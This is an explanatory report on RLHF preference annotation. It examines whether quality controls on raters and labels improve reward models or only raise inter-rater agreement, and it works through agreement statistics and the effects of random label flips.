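# Do annotation quality controls improve reward models, or only raise agreement between raters?

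## How preference labels are made, checked and turned into a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's opinions of their output. A rater reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Developers collect thousands of these preference labels and use them to train the model to give the kind of response that raters chose. This report uses "rater" for the people other papers call annotators, labelers or contractors.

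Raters make mistakes, get tired, misread instructions and hold different opinions, so their labels conflict. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) reported that the raters behind InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained this way, agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Developers respond with quality controls, which select, remove, combine or correct raters or their labels before training starts. These controls cost money and usually raise the agreement rate, but higher agreement does not necessarily mean a better model. In *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023) surveyed the standard methods and noted that only a few studies had closely examined how those methods affect quality.

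### From two responses to a trained policy

Suppose a user asks whether water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, and the model produces two responses. The first correctly answers yes in two sentences and gives air pressure as the reason. The second is friendly and five paragraphs long, but wrongly answers no. A rater reads both and marks the first as better. The prompt, the two responses and the rater's mark make up a preference pair, in which the marked response is called "chosen" and the other "rejected". *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) describes this as the minimum that every preference dataset contains.

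The format varies between projects. The InstructGPT raters ranked between four and nine responses at a time, which gives between six and 36 pairs per prompt. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, an NVIDIA dataset, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) gave raters seven options: three strengths of preference in each direction, and one for when neither response is valid. They left out a tie option to make raters look harder at small differences.

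To learn from the marks, developers need a rule that connects a choice to a score. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \text{where } \Delta = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

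Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A difference of 1 gives the response with the higher reward a 73% chance, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, so a reward has no meaning by itself. The model allows some disagreement, since two raters with identical tastes will sometimes choose differently when the rewards are close, but it assumes that one reward function fits everybody.

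The reward model is an estimate of that function. Developers typically take a language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjust the weights to make this loss small:

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The symbol $y_w$ stands for the chosen response, $y_l$ for the rejected one, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the dataset. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigns to the rater's choice. Suppose the reward model gives the correct answer about boiling water a score of 1.5 and the friendly wrong one 0.5. If the rater chose the correct answer, the probability of that choice is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the rater clicked the wrong button, the same scores would give a loss of 1.31, and the next training step would raise the wrong answer's score, because the formula treats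 an accidental click the same as a deliberate choice.

Developers set some pairs aside before training. Held-out accuracy is the share of these pairs on which the reward model scores the chosen response higher. Developers use this measure most often to judge a reward model.

In the reinforcement learning stage the reward model takes over from the raters. The policy, which is the language model that people will eventually use, generates responses to new prompts. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) changes the policy's weights so as to raise the scores. The objective has two terms:

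$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The second term penalises the policy $\pi$ for moving away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model it started as. The KL divergence measures how far it has moved, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that distance is penalised. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that without this penalty the policy could drift to responses on which the reward model is no longer accurate, or collapse into a few high-scoring ones. Raters never see most of the responses at this stage, so a mistaken label affects the policy only through what the reward model generalised from it, which may be nothing or a great deal.

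The method that Rafailov and colleagues proposed, direct preference optimization (DPO), leaves the separate reward model out. They start from a known result: the policy that maximises the objective above has the form

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \log Z(x)\big]$$

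$Z(x)$ is very expensive to compute, but it depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley–Terry model only ever uses the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the algebra line by line). What remains is a loss that developers can apply to the policy directly:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

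This is the reward model's loss with a different expression in place of the reward. Training makes the chosen response more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it was under the starting model. The update is largest on pairs that the policy currently ranks in the opposite order to the label, and mislabelled pairs will often be among them.

### Where developers intervene

Developers can apply quality controls to raters, pairs, labels or instructions, and large projects tend to apply them to several of these at once.

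Developers begin by screening raters. Ouyang and colleagues had candidates rank sample responses, compared the rankings with the researchers' own, and applied a soft cutoff at 75% agreement. They also tested candidates on sensitive content. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) reads this screening as a sign that the raters' job was to extend the designers' judgement rather than supply their own. Other projects screen for expertise. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, the successor to the NVIDIA dataset above, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) required relevant degrees for science questions, software engineering experience for code, and fluency for other languages. Many developers also train raters on practice tasks and mix control items with known answers into the real work. A rater who keeps failing the control items or departing from the majority may lose the job, and Klie and colleagues recommend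 then redoing that rater's labels.

The main control on pairs is to drop those on which raters disagree. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, three to five raters labelled most pairs on a scale from −3 to 3. Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar labels for each pair and dropped the pair if those three spanned more than two points. Labels of −3, −1, 2 and 3, for example, leave −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so the pair is dropped. This rule removed about 10% of pairs. The team also excluded from training the 22% of pairs whose average rounded to zero. *Omni-Reward* (2025), a dataset that also covers images and other media, removed 15% of its samples for lack of consensus among raters. Klie and colleagues advise finding out why raters disagree before filtering, because filtering can make a dataset less diverse.

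Controls on labels leave the pair in place and try to improve the mark on it. These are the common ones:

- Repeat labels: several raters judge the same pair independently. The budget then covers fewer different pairs.
- Voting: the developer takes the majority's choice, or an average on a graded scale. A more elaborate version, which Dawid and Skene introduced in 1979, estimates each rater's typical errors and weights the votes to match.
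- Adjudication: an expert looks at the conflicting labels and settles on one.
- Outlier removal: the developer discards the label that sits furthest from the others and keeps the rest.
- Correction by models: software looks for labels that are probably wrong, then deletes the pair or swaps chosen and rejected. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, describe three detectors of this sort: an AI judge that scores both responses, a set of reward models trained on the dataset itself, and a committee of outside reward models that votes.

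When raters are confused, developers can also clarify the instructions by rewriting the guidelines, adding examples or answering questions as they come up. Ouyang and colleagues did this throughout their project, partly in a shared chat room. But rewriting the guidelines can also change what raters are asked to judge. Ouyang and colleagues told the same raters to put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A response could therefore win under one rule and lose under the other even if nobody made a mistake.

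It is often hard to tell from a paper which of these steps the researchers took. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to review 1,603 papers from the main computational linguistics venues, covering all kinds of annotation. They found rater training mentioned for 18.7% of the annotation tasks and released guidelines for 34.1%. They note that a step may have been taken even if the paper doesn't mention it.

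### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of pairs to which two raters give the same label. It is easy to read and easy to overrate, because two people who choose between two responses by tossing coins will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Take two raters who have each judged the same 100 pairs (the numbers are invented):

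| | Rater B picks first response | Rater B picks second response | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A picks first response | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Rater A picks second response | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

They agree on 45 + 30 = 75 pairs, so $p_o = 0.75$. Rater A picks the first response 60% of the time and rater B 55%. If their choices had nothing to do with each other, both would pick the first response on 0.60 × 0.55 = 33% of pairs and both would pick the second on 0.40 × 0.45 = 18%. That makes $p_e = 0.51$, and

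$$\kappa = \frac{0.75 - 0.51}{1 - 0.51} = \frac{0.24}{0.49} \approx 0.49$$

The two raters' agreement is about halfway between chance and perfect. The same calculation would give a kappa of roughly 0.45 for InstructGPT's 72.6% agreement rate, if raters chose each side of a comparison about equally often.

Kappa depends heavily on how lopsided the labels are. If the four cells were 70, 15, 10 and 5, the raters would still agree on 75 pairs, but both would favour the first response so often that chance alone would produce 71% agreement, and kappa would fall to 0.14. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) reports a real case with AI judges instead of human raters. The judges agreed on 84.3% of labels for whether a response was faithful to its sources, but their Fleiss' kappa, a relative of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters, was lower because 86% of the responses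 fell into a single category.

On a graded scale, the distance between two labels matters. Weighted kappa accounts for this by penalizing large gaps more than small ones, and with quadratic weights the penalty grows with the square of the gap. *HelpSteer2* (2024), the collection of ratings that *HelpSteer2-Preference* extends, uses weighted kappa for this reason.

Krippendorff's alpha approaches the matter from the side of disagreement:

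$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the disagreement observed in the labels, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if all the labels were shuffled across the pairs. For the table above, $D_o$ is 0.25 and $D_e$ is about 0.49, so alpha is also 0.49, though the two statistics will not always match. Alpha has the advantage of working with any number of raters, graded scales and missing labels. In a large preference dataset, most labels are missing because each rater sees only a small part of the data.

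Krippendorff regards an alpha of 0.8 or more as reliable and allows only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.8. By that standard, the alpha of 0.701 that *Omni-Reward* reports as "substantial agreement" supports only tentative conclusions. Klie and colleagues call all such thresholds arbitrary. They also stress that agreement is necessary for good labels but not sufficient, because agreement statistics compare raters with each other, not with a right answer.

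### From agreement to behaviour

*HelpSteer2-Preference* shows how much quality controls can raise an agreement statistic. Weighted kappa was 0.489 on the raw labels. It rose to 0.843 after the developers kept the three most similar labels for each pair and dropped pairs with a wide spread, and to 0.878 after they also removed pairs whose labels averaged zero. Kappa rose because the controls selected for agreement, without any rater changing a label, so the increase doesn't show whether the reward model improved.

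A control has to pass its benefit along a chain before a user of the model notices any of it:

1. The control changes agreement between raters.
2. The reward model trained on the controlled data reaches a higher held-out accuracy.
3. It also does better against an independent standard, such as expert judgements or problems with checkable answers, which the original raters had no part in making.
4. The policy trained with it behaves better.

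(With DPO there is no separate reward model to test, but the log-ratio inside the DPO loss acts as a reward, and developers can check its accuracy in the same way.)

Higher agreement between raters may not improve a reward model's held-out accuracy, because training averages over many thousands of pairs and scattered labeling errors may already have been cancelling out. Dropping pairs that raters disagree on also leaves fewer pairs to learn from. Held-out accuracy can also rise while accuracy against an independent standard stays the same, since the held-out pairs usually come from the same raters and share their mistakes. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) makes the same point about testing a finished model with the raters who trained it. It calls the practice "perilous" because success shows that the model fits those raters' evaluations, but not whether the evaluations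 capture what the developers care about.

A reward model that is accurate on a test set may not produce a better policy. The test set measures how well the model ranks existing responses, but reinforcement learning moves the policy towards whatever responses score highest, and these may be unlike any in the test set. If the reward model overrates a single feature, that can be enough to make the policy worse.

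*Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that preference data often has no true label to check against, which makes it hard to measure how label quality affects the finished model. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) raise the more basic question of whether a rater's click expresses a preference at all.

A quality control can improve labels without raising agreement. If new instructions tell raters to look up factual claims before choosing, some will do it carefully and others won't, so agreement may well fall for a while even as more labels are correct.

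## Why agreement can rise without labels becoming more correct

The "quality" of labels can mean their reliability or their validity. Labels are reliable if different raters, working separately, produce the same ones, and valid if they record what the developer set out to measure. Labels can be reliable without being valid. Artstein and Poesio (2008) note in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that two witnesses who share a prejudice can give matching accounts of an event and both be wrong.

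When raters label preferences, they can also misread the question in the same way. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. A rater who always takes it to mean "informative" will give the same answers when shown the same pairs again, and a team of such raters will agree with each other. If the developer wanted emotional support, the labels are reliable but not valid, and collecting more from the same team won't reveal the problem.

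### What an agreement rate implies about accuracy

Suppose every preference pair has one correct label and each of two raters finds it with probability $a$. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that a mistake by one rater makes a mistake by the other no more likely. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, because two people who pick the wrong one of two responses have picked the same one:

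$$A = a^2 + (1-a)^2$$

If two raters make independent errors and each is right 80% of the time, both are right on 64% of pairs and both wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) uses the general form $p_i p_j + (1-p_i)(1-p_j)$ for two observers with accuracies $p_i$ and $p_j$. A rater at 95% and a rater at 70% also agree on 68% of pairs, so the agreement rate doesn't show whether one rater is much better than the other. Raters do differ in reliability. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates a reliability score for each rater in MultiPref, a preference dataset, and most scores fall between 0.5 and 0.8.

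Developers usually know $A$ and want $a$. Solving for it gives

$$a = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2A - 1}}{2}$$

An agreement rate of 72% implies an accuracy of about 83%, so a rate that looks poor may mean that five labels in six are correct. But the equation has a second solution, about 17%, and raters with that accuracy would agree just as often. Few raters are that bad overall, but they might be on one kind of pair, such as a confident wrong answer against a hedged right one.

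The 83% is also too high if some pairs are harder than others. If raters are right 95% of the time on the easy half of a dataset and 65% of the time on the hard half, their average accuracy is 80%. They agree on 90.5% of the easy pairs and 54.5% of the hard ones, or 72.5% overall, which the formula converts to an accuracy of nearly 84%.

Raters' errors are probably not independent either. Geirhos and colleagues asked people and neural networks to name the objects in distorted images. People failed on the same images much more often than they would have if their errors were independent. The networks were less accurate than the people but more consistent with one another about which images they got wrong. Preference raters judge text rather than images, but they probably share at least as many habits as the people in that study. The Geirhos measure can't test whether preference raters make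 the same errors, because it requires the correct answers. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) adds that the measure can't be high when two observers differ greatly in accuracy.

If both raters always pick the longer response, they agree on 100% of pairs, and their accuracy is the share of pairs in which the longer response is better. That share could be 60% if length is a weak sign of quality, or 40% if the model pads its worst answers.

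Raters who always choose the longer response will agree perfectly, even after agreement is corrected for chance. If the longer response comes first in half the pairs, each rater picks "first" half the time, so chance agreement is 50%. But the raters agree on every pair, so kappa is 1.

### Three ways for agreement to rise

Agreement rises when raters make fewer mistakes, when the pairs become easier, or when the raters become more alike. The invented figures below start from the half-easy, half-hard dataset above, with 1,000 pairs and one rater's label on each. In the last row, raters judge the easy pairs as before but always pick the longer response in the hard pairs, where it is better 60% of the time.

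| | Pairs | Agreement | Correct labels | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 72.5% | 80% | 200 |
| Raters make half as many mistakes | 1,000 | 83% | 90% | 100 |
| Developer drops the hard pairs | 500 | 90.5% | 95% | 25 |
| Raters follow length on hard pairs | 1,000 | 95% | 77.5% | 225 |

The highest agreement in the table belongs to the least accurate labels.

When the agreement rate rises, a developer hopes it is because raters are making fewer mistakes. This might happen if raters have more time or a search tool for checking facts. The dataset then keeps all its pairs and has 100 fewer wrong labels.

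Dropping the hard pairs also raises the share of correct labels, but the raters are no more accurate than before. The developer discards 175 wrong labels and 325 right ones, and the reward model gets no training on close comparisons. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, attribute much of the variation in agreement to the gap in quality between the two responses. They show two pairs of summaries from the same dataset, one with 22 votes split evenly and the other with all 22 votes for the same summary. They argue that maximising agreement can fill a dataset with comparisons from which a model learns little.

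Pairs can also become easier without any filtering if the responses come from a different source. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained an OpenAI model to summarise Reddit posts and measured how often the researchers agreed with each other. They agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, between two summaries sampled from the same policy, and about 80% of the time on the easiest, between a baseline model's summary and one written by a person. A team that moved from the hard comparisons to the easy ones would gain about 15 points of agreement from the same people. The scoring rule also matters. When Stiennon and colleagues compared raters with researchers, they left out comparisons on which either person was indifferent.

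When raters become more alike, their errors can become systematic, meaning that they favour a particular feature of the responses. The hard half of the dataset starts with 175 wrong labels. If those errors are random, they are unrelated to the content of the responses and favour no particular feature. After the raters start judging by length, the dataset is the same size, but the hard half has 200 wrong labels, all favouring the longer response.

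### How raters become more alike

Instructions alone can raise agreement. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20 and had them all label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group answered according to their personal feeling and agreed 73.9% of the time, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.20. The second group was given detailed guidelines and asked whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. They agreed 93.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.78. The third group answered the same question as the second with only a short definition, and agreed no more than the first group, at 72.5% and a kappa of 0.15.

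All raters saw the same posts and nobody removed any raters, so neither easier items nor filtering explains the rise in agreement. Whether the rise was an improvement depends on the purpose of the labels. Röttger and colleagues call a project prescriptive if raters are supposed to apply one belief set out in the guidelines, and descriptive if they are supposed to report their own beliefs. In a prescriptive project, the correct label is the one the guidelines imply, so disagreement shows that somebody misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are inadequate. Agreement is then a useful, if noisy, measure of quality. In a descriptive project, there is no single correct label, and agreement at best measures how subjective the task is.

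Even in a prescriptive project, raters can agree because they misread the guidelines in the same way, or because they correctly follow guidelines that contain the developer's mistake. The experiment compared raters with each other, so it doesn't show how many of the second group's labels matched the guidelines. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that raters record which guideline they used for each label, which would at least reveal when raters chose the same label for different reasons.

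Many preference projects fall between the two types. Stiennon and colleagues gave their raters a list of qualities to look for in a summary, roughly in order of importance, and told them that there were no firm rules for weighing these against each other. Raters were expected to learn how to do so "through practice and feedback". During paid training, they saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept only raters who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough.

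On the subset of comparisons that the researchers had labelled most, hired raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4 points). The margins of error overlap, so the gap may be chance. If errors were independent, these figures would make the raters about 90% accurate and the researchers about 84%, even though the project's stated goal was summaries that were good by the researchers' own judgement. But accuracy calculated from agreement measures closeness to whatever the group tends to choose, so errors that everyone in the group shares are counted as correct.

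Working conditions can also raise agreement between raters. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers on data annotation published between 2020 and 2025. It describes workers who suppress their own view and guess what the client wants, because they may otherwise not get paid. It also reports that people who check a machine's suggested label tend to confirm it if it looks plausible. Two raters who both accept the suggestion will agree even if neither has looked closely at the item.

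Munir and colleagues also argue that a majority vote can silence minority views on questions such as toxicity, where people reasonably differ. Their claim that high kappa or alpha scores require removing dissenting raters or labels is too strong, since Röttger and colleagues raised kappa from 0.20 to 0.78 without removing anyone. The review by Munir and colleagues covers all kinds of annotation and groups its findings by theme, so it can't show how much of the agreement in a given preference dataset comes from any of these pressures.

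### What a discussion might change

Stiennon and colleagues report one more figure for the researchers. When they discussed comparisons with each other, their agreement rose to about 95%.

Some of the increase in agreement could come from correcting mistakes. One researcher might point out that a summary invents a fact, and the other, who had missed it, would change their answer. The two might also settle a question of taste, such as whether covering the whole post matters more than being brief, but this makes the labels more correct only if they settle on a good convention. Or one researcher might give way to a more confident colleague and copy their label. The comparisons that were discussed may also not have been typical. The paper gives no breakdown, so the 95% can't be read as the accuracy that careful raters would reach.

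It is also a different kind of number from the 65% and 80%, because the standard definition of agreement, which Artstein and Poesio quote from a 1955 paper by Scott, requires that the two people work independently. For a similar reason, *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a study in which raters classified a language model's answers, reports kappa for the labels the raters gave before they talked.

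A developer could learn more by later having the same people judge new pairs separately. Their agreement should stay high if they had learned to spot invented facts or had settled on a convention, but fall back if one had been deferring to the other. To tell the first two explanations apart, someone would still have to check the summaries against the posts.

Discussion can help. Munir and colleagues cite work on hate speech in conflict zones, where disagreement reached 71% and discussion between local experts revealed context that a label alone leaves out.

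### Random and patterned disagreement

It is hard to tell from real data whether shared habits do more damage than scattered mistakes, because nobody has the true labels. Reidsma and Carletta (2008) therefore used simulated data in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*. They generated 3,000 items, each with one feature and one of five true labels, and made 200 versions of the dataset with labels corrupted to imitate a human rater, with kappas ranging from 0 to 1. For each version, they trained a small neural network on 2,000 of the items and tested it on the other 1,000, both against the corrupted labels, which are all a developer would normally have, and against the true ones.

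When the errors were random, the network scored higher against the true labels than against the corrupted ones, even at very low kappas. The errors had no pattern for it to learn, so it often gave the right answer where the test label was wrong.

The researchers then made the simulated rater overuse the rarest label, and the result reversed. At low kappas, the network scored better against the corrupted labels than against the true ones, because it had learned to overuse the same label and those errors matched the corrupted labels. The kappa below which this happened depended on how strongly the feature predicted the true label. When the link was very strong, scores were inflated only below a kappa of about 0.55, but when it was weak, they could be inflated even above 0.8, the level that Krippendorff regards as reliable.

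Two datasets with the same kappa can therefore need opposite treatment, and testing against labels from the same raters can make the worse dataset look better. But the exact thresholds shouldn't be applied to reward models, because the simulation had only one feature, while a reward model can learn far more patterns from whole responses.

Reidsma and Carletta suggest testing whether two raters' labels are still correlated on the items where they disagree. If the disagreement is random, they shouldn't be. This test doesn't work for a choice between two responses, because raters who disagree have always chosen opposite ones. A developer could instead check whether one of the raters picked the longer response in most of the pairs they disagreed on. But that can only reveal habits that some raters have and others lack, because a habit shared by every rater produces no disagreement.

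### What low agreement rules out

Agreement is still worth measuring, because a low rate puts a limit on how good the labels can be. If each pair has a correct label, then every time two raters disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. At 72% agreement they disagree on 28% of pairs, so at least 14% of their labels are wrong. In general, their average accuracy must lie in this range:

$$\frac{1-A}{2} \;\le\; \text{average accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{1+A}{2}$$

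This holds whether or not their errors are independent. At 50% agreement, their average accuracy can't be above 75%, while at 100% agreement it could be anything from 0 to 100%.

The limit applies to the labels, not to the reward model, which can average out random errors if it has enough data. But when agreement is close to chance, the labels may contain very little signal. Raters who are right 55% of the time agree on 50.5% of pairs, which is hard to distinguish from the 50% expected by chance.

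*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) describes such a case among experts who rated AI responses about mental health. The intraclass correlation for how well the responses handled boundaries was 0.087, which means that only roughly 9% of the variation in ratings came from differences between the responses. The rest came from the raters and from noise. A reward model trained on such ratings would learn the raters' quirks as much as the quality of the responses. The experts disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a wrong label could do the most harm. Gooding and Mansoor provide some direct evidence from summaries. Of the four reward models they trained, the one trained on the lowest-agreement pairs was the least accurate.

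Agreement can be measured without labelling every comparison twice. Stiennon and colleagues collected only one label for most comparisons, but drew 10–20% of each rater's questions from a shared pool. They treated the resulting agreement rates as "crude measures of quality" and showed raters the cases where their labels differed.

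## What random label errors do to a reward model

With enough data, random errors largely cancel out, as they did in Reidsma and Carletta's simulation. But they still shrink the differences between rewards, and the reward model needs more pairs to learn the same thing.

### Why the favourite stays the favourite

Suppose that a share $p$ of raters would choose response A over response B if nobody made a slip. Now swap each label with probability $\varepsilon$, the flip rate, whatever the responses contain. A label in favour of A comes either from a rater who chose A and whose label survived, or from one who chose B and whose label flipped:

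$$p' = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p$$

Subtracting one half from both sides shows what happens to A's lead:

$$p' - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2\varepsilon)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

When the flip rate $\varepsilon$ is below one half, random flips shrink a majority for A but don't reverse it. With 20% flips, a 73% majority falls to 64% and a 95% majority to 77%. At 50% flips, every pair splits evenly, and above that the labels favour the wrong response.

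Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, prove that the usual training loss is lowest when the reward model predicts exactly these diluted probabilities. They prove the same for DPO, with the log-ratio in place of the reward. Converted back into differences in reward, the probabilities look like this:

| True reward gap | Learned gap, 10% flips | Learned gap, 20% flips | Learned gap, 30% flips |
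|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 1.83 | 1.22 | 0.76 |
| Unlimited | 2.20 | 1.39 | 0.85 |

The last row has a ceiling because a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels goes to B even if every rater prefers A. The largest gap that the reward model can learn is $\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$. Flips therefore squeeze large gaps more than small ones, and a terrible response can end up with a score not far below that of a mediocre one. (Some altered training losses undo this squeeze, given a good guess at $\varepsilon$.)

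Random flips also stop the data from fitting the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Under that model, reward gaps add up, so if A is 1 point better than B and B is 1 point better than C, A is 2 points better than C. After 20% of the labels are flipped, the two smaller gaps appear to be 0.57 each, which add up to 1.14, but the direct comparison of A with C gives 0.99. No three scores match all three comparisons, so training can fit them only approximately.

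The compromise can put two responses in the wrong order if raters never compare them directly. Suppose A is 3 points better than C, and raters compare those two. D is 2.8 points better than C, but raters only compare D with E and E with C, where E is halfway between D and C. When 20% of the labels are flipped, A appears to be 1.22 points ahead of C and D appears to be 0.76 + 0.76 = 1.52 points ahead, so D ranks above A even though A is better.

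The derivation also assumes that the dataset is large, the reward model is flexible enough to learn the probabilities, and every label is equally likely to be flipped. The last assumption matters most. In *Learning Where It Matters* (2026), swapping 10% of labels according to response length hurt a DPO model more than swapping 40% at random.

### What the errors cost in data

When A's lead is smaller, it takes more votes to see that A is ahead. If $n$ raters vote on a close pair, the share voting for A has a standard error of about $1/(2\sqrt{n})$. Flips multiply the lead by $1-2\varepsilon$ and leave the standard error almost unchanged. To reach the same confidence, $n$ has to grow by a factor of

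$$\frac{1}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2}$$

If 55% of raters prefer A, it takes about 400 votes for A's expected lead to reach two standard errors. If random errors flip 20% of the votes, A's expected share falls to 53%, and reaching the same margin takes about 1,100 votes.

| Flip rate | Labels needed, compared with no flips | What 10,000 labels are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 times | 6,400 |
| 20% | 2.8 times | 3,600 |
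| 30% | 6.3 times | 1,600 |
| 40% | 25 times | 400 |
| 45% | 100 times | 100 |

Most pairs in a preference dataset have a single label, and the reward model pools what it learns from pairs that have something in common, such as those where one response invents a fact. The same rule applies roughly to the pooled labels. Random flips multiply the number of votes needed by a larger factor when the preference is clear, about ten at 20% flips if 95% of raters prefer A, but a clear preference takes so few votes to establish that the developer will hardly notice the increase.

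As the share of randomly flipped labels grows, the reward model gets worse slowly at first and then very quickly. A developer with plenty of data may see no difference between 0% and 20% flips, but then find that the model fails somewhere above 40%.

### What happened when researchers flipped labels

Researchers test the effect of random label errors by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of a dataset's pairs, then training a reward model on the result. In 2024, Shen and colleagues did this with four datasets (HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, LMSYS Arena and SafeRLHF) and four models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. With 30% of labels flipped, the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best held-out accuracy. They did similarly well on RewardBench, a public test set of response pairs about chat, safety and reasoning.

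These percentages make the models look more robust than they are, because a model that guesses is right half the time. If the best accuracy was 70%, guessing would keep 71% of it. A reward model that kept 79% would be right on 55% of pairs and would have lost about three quarters of its advantage over guessing, while one that kept 95% would have lost less than a fifth. "Robust to noise" therefore describes some of these results much better than others. Llama 2 7B kept 79% on HH-RLHF. The chat version kept 93%, but its developers had already trained it on part of that dataset.

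Shen and colleagues also found that the predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5. The formula implies this, since a well-fitted model should never predict a probability above 0.7 when 30% of labels are flipped. For UltraFeedback, the flips reduced the calibration error from 0.183 to 0.086. Calibration error is the average gap between the probabilities a model predicts and how often those predictions come true, and it can fall without the model getting better at judging responses. A model that gives every response a 50% chance has no calibration error, because each pair enters the calculation twice, once in each order. The flips made the reward model less overconfident but gave it no new information about which responses are good.

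In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), Wu trained two reward models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on HH-RLHF with up to 50% of the labels swapped. With 10% swapped, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, and the smaller model's accuracy was still above 61% with 30% swapped. The reward margin, the average gap in reward between chosen and rejected responses, shrank much sooner. It halved at 16% swapped in the smaller model and 33% in the larger one. If a model fit the data perfectly, swapping 25% of the labels would at least halve the gap on every pair, so real networks follow the formula only loosely.

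Wu also found that the reward model's scores depended more on response length as the labels became more random, which the formula doesn't predict. The correlation between score and length was 0.16 with the original labels and 0.39 with 50% of them swapped. Labels swapped at that rate are random and contain no preference for long responses, so the dependence must have come from somewhere else, perhaps the underlying language model.

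Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, tested graded labels. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on HelpSteer2, whose raters use a seven-point scale, and replaced some of the labels with random points on the scale. They then tested the results on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, a similar test set:

| Labels replaced at random | RewardBench average | RM-Bench average |
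|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | 0.654 |
| 25% | 0.804 | 0.655 |
| 50% | 0.757 | 0.629 |
| 75% | 0.722 | 0.597 |
| 100% | 0.532 | 0.452 |

The percentages on the left are the share of labels replaced with random points on the scale, not the share of preferences reversed. A random point lands on the opposite side of the scale three times in seven, so replacing 25% of labels reverses about 11% of preferences, and replacing 50% reverses about 21%. HelpSteer2 also has fewer than 9,000 training pairs, which leaves little data for averaging out errors.

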